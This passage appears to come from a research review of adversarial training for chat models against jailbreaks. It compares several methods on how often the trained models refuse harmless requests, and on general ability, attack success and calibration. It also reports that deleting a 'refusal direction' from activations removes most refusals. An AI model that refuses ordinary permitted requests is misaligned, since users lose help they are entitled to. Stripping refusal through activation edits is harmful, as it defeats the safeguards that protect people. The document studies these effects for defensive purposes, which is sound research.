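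Over-refusal rose with both kinds of adversarial training in all four models, though for Qwen2-7B the increase was only two or three requests out of 130. Safety fine-tuning raised it too. On three of the models, ReFAT and safety fine-tuning led to similar over-refusal. But two of those three, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, resisted attacks slightly less well after ReFAT than after safety fine-tuning, so the similarity doesn't show that a model can gain robustness without more over-refusal.

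The LATPC rows understate the effect of the training because they include the correction. Without the correction, over-refusal was 52.3% for Llama3-8B, 83.1% for Mistral-7B and 48.5% for Gemma-7B. These rates are 25 to 34 points higher than with safety fine-tuning, which suggests that the adversary causes a large part of the over-refusal, though differences in training data might account for some of the gap.

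Yi and colleagues report two over-refusal rates for Llama3-8B with the correction, 26.2% in their main comparison and 36.2% in a later one. The later figure matches their statement that the correction lowers over-refusal by 16.1 points. If 36.2% is correct, LATPC refuses more harmless requests than ReFAT on this model, contrary to their claim that it does best among the adversarial methods.

### Larger losses in newer comparisons

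Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, tested five latent methods on three models. Their own method searches for many perturbations at once, favouring those that change the model's later layers strongly and in different ways. It does this by maximising the nuclear norm of the changes, which is about 1.41 for two changes of length 1 in the same direction and 2 for two at right angles. In the table, general ability is the average of three tests covering science, mathematics and common misconceptions. The harmfulness score rates responses to seven kinds of jailbreak, with lower scores being better.

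| Model | Training | General ability (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Mean harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 79.4 | 5.6 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted latent | 75.1 | 21.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chen and colleagues | 76.8 | 12.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 63.9 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Targeted latent | 61.9 | 38.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Chen and colleagues | 63.1 | 19.5 | 4.2 |
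| Mistral-7B | Original | 58.1 | 1.2 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Targeted latent | 56.8 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Chen and colleagues | 57.3 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

All 15 adversarially trained models refused more harmless requests than their originals and scored 0.8 to 5.4 points lower on the general tests. The comparison did not include a model fine-tuned without an adversary, so ordinary fine-tuning may explain some of both changes. Chen and colleagues trained such a control on Qwen2.5-7B for another experiment, holding everything else constant. It fitted the refusal examples best but remained much easier to attack, so the robustness came from the perturbations. They did not report how often this control refused harmless requests.

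The two studies agree closely on Llama-3-8B, where the original model refuses about 10% of harmless requests and the ReFAT version about 30%. They disagree widely on Mistral-7B, although both tested the same version. Yi and colleagues measured 22.5% for the original and 45.7% for ReFAT, while Chen and colleagues measured 1.2% and 3.6%. Different samples of requests or methods of detecting refusals could explain the gap. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that an automatic safety judge usually gave lower over-refusal rates for fine-tuned Gemma models than a search for typical refusal phrases. A refusal is safe content, so a judge designed to detect unsafe content can miss it. Over-refusal rates are therefore comparable only within a study.

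Both groups also trained on some OR-Bench requests, and Chen and colleagues tested on different ones. Even so, models trained with either method might refuse harmless requests more often when the requests are less like those used in training.

### Over-refusal is not a fixed price

*MixAT* used a different set of harmless requests, XSTest, and a stricter measure of attack success, which counts a harmful request if any of several jailbreaks works. These are some of its results for Zephyr-7B:

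| Perturbation used in training | MMLU (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | At least one attack succeeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 56.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Computed text (R2D2) | 56.1 | 33.6 | 77.5 |
| Token representations (CAT) | 54.8 | 50.8 | 70.0 |
| Activations (LAT SFT) | 22.9 | 38.4 | 52.5 |
| Rephrased requests (PAP-AT) | 56.4 | 94.0 | 77.5 |
| Rephrasing and token representations (MixAT) | 55.8 | 74.0 | 15.0 |
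| MixAT with computed text added | 55.9 | 56.4 | 7.5 |

R2D2 and training on rephrased requests left the model equally vulnerable by this measure, but one of the resulting models answered a third of the harmless requests and the other answered nearly all of them. Over-refusal therefore depends on more than how robust a defence makes the model. However, the two most robust models in the table answered far fewer harmless requests than the original. On Llama3-8B, MixAT reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 98.0% to 40.0%, while the MMLU score fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%.

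The latent method in the table reduced MMLU to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This looks like a failed training run rather than a typical effect of latent training, since another latent version still scored 55.4%, though it left the model almost as easy to attack as before.

The loss of ability also seems small on harder problems. *AdvChain* (2025) tuned two models that reason step by step on examples that include corrections of excessive hesitation. Scores on mathematics and programming fell in five of six comparisons, by at most two points. *AdvChain* also reports much less over-refusal than in conventionally safety-trained models, though over-refusal may still be higher than in the original models.

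### Why harmless requests are affected first

As a simplified example, suppose a model scores each request by how harmful it seems and refuses anything above 0.5. A question about the weather scores 0, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program scores 0.4, and a harmful request scores 1. An attack lowers the harmful request's score from 1 to 0.3. If training then lowers the threshold to 0.25, the model refuses the attacked request, but it also refuses the question about the computer program, while still answering the one about the weather.

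In this example, over-refusal corresponds to lost clean accuracy in an image classifier, because both are mistakes on unaltered inputs. MMLU accuracy is a poor counterpart, because MMLU questions are far from the boundary between answering and refusing, and the attacks used in training don't target the model's knowledge. A small change in MMLU accuracy therefore doesn't show that language models are free of the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness found in image classifiers.

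Yi and colleagues' analysis of activations supports part of this account. Before adversarial training, the activations for harmless requests that look harmful were grouped with those for other harmless requests, but afterwards they lay between the harmless and harmful groups. Training had changed how the model represented these requests, which moving a threshold alone would not do.

The attack in the example is also one-sided. Adversarial training for image classifiers normally attacks every class, so a boundary that moves too far towards one class causes errors there. Many chat-model defences attack only harmful requests. Chen and colleagues perturb harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and train the model to answer the harmless ones as the original model would. Their method had the lowest over-refusal of the five on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not on Mistral-7B. Training on the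 same data while perturbing only harmful requests would show whether perturbing the harmless ones reduces over-refusal.

### How the model represents refusal

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines what adversarial training changes inside Llama-2-7B-chat. The researchers compared the original model with one trained on perturbed token representations and one trained on perturbed activations in the fourth layer. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they calculated the difference in activations, then found the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences.

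| Model | First direction (%) | Second direction (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4 | 4.8 | 54.2 |
| Perturbed token representations | 43.8 | 4.8 | 48.6 |
| Perturbed activations | 54 | 20 | 74 |

Latent adversarial training concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless instructions in two directions. Adversarial training on token representations didn't, so this concentration isn't a general result of adversarial training.

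The concentration may also make refusal easier to remove. Abbas and colleagues calculated a single "refusal direction" for each model and deleted it from that model's activations. The original model then refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the latent-trained model 16.9% and the model trained on token representations 38.1%. With 520 requests, the 3.5-point difference between the first two could easily be chance, although Abbas and colleagues describe the latent-trained model as notably worse. Better evidence suggests that the latent-trained model's refusal direction was more damaging in general, because deleting it from any of the three models reduced refusals more than deleting either of the other directions.

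These results provide little evidence about whether people can understand the model. A compact representation might help a researcher find where refusal occurs, but Abbas and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the two directions or predict refusals from them. They acknowledge that they are uncertain exactly what the directions mean. The share of variation also doesn't measure superposition, because it doesn't count how many features use the same neurons.

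### Little evidence on confidence

A test of whether adversarial training harms a chat model's calibration needs a control model that gets ordinary fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that language models are generally well calibrated at predicting the next token after their initial training, but that the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants makes their calibration much worse. A researcher who compared the adversarially trained model only with the original model could therefore mistake a general effect of fine-tuning for an effect of adversarial training.

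The main comparisons by Yi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and *MixAT* don't report calibration. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies the effect of attacks rather than of adversarial training. It finds that the error in the confidence models state in words is high both before and after an attack.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) compare standard and adversarial training in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*. With adversarial training, the expected calibration error rose from 14.2% to 15.7% on question answering, from 10.9% to 12.8% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 8.8% to 10.3% on sorting texts by topic. Accuracy fell by about one point on each task. If the models were overconfident and their confidence stayed the same, the lower accuracy would account for much of the increase in calibration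 error.

These figures deserve little weight. The paper doesn't name the models or datasets, so nobody can check the results against other work. Its theory is unreliable too, since the proof of its main theorem reverses an inequality and another proof contains an unfinished drafting remark.

In an older study of the film-review classifier, Jia and colleagues looked at reviews that a model classified correctly until the attack changed them. The standard model had been more than 70% confident in its original answer for 92% of these reviews, compared with 14% for the robust model. Its low confidence thus gave some warning that a review was easy to attack. But the robust model may have been less confident about all reviews, as many robust image classifiers are. Raina and colleagues found that extreme confidence can make a text classifier look robust when it isn't, so future tests also need attacks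 that correct for this effect.

### Side effects that refusal tests do not measure

Chat-model studies often test unfamiliar jailbreaks, which doesn't measure ordinary accuracy on unfamiliar data. Protection against jailbreaks also carries over unevenly to new attacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, targeted latent training reduced the harmfulness score from 15.8 to 6.4 when the attack translated requests into other languages, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 when it disguised them as code. A generalization test comparable to those on corrupted images would give the models harmless tasks in unfamiliar dialects, formats or subject areas.

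Models might over-refuse partly because they rely on spurious cues. Words such as "kill" often appear in harmful requests, and a model that relies on them will refuse the question about the frozen program. Researchers could test whether adversarial training increases this reliance by varying the wording and intent of requests independently and comparing refusals before and after training.

Input gradients are harder to compare because the gradient for a token is a long list of numbers with no natural visual form. Researchers can reduce it to one importance score per word and test whether the highest-scoring words determine the model's answer.

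Vision-language models, which combine a language model with an image encoder, would allow a closer comparison. The encoder takes pixels as input, so researchers can train it with the same attacks and perturbation budgets as an image classifier. They could then connect a standard and a robust version of the encoder to the same language model and test whether the side effects found in image classifiers also appear in the combined model's output text.
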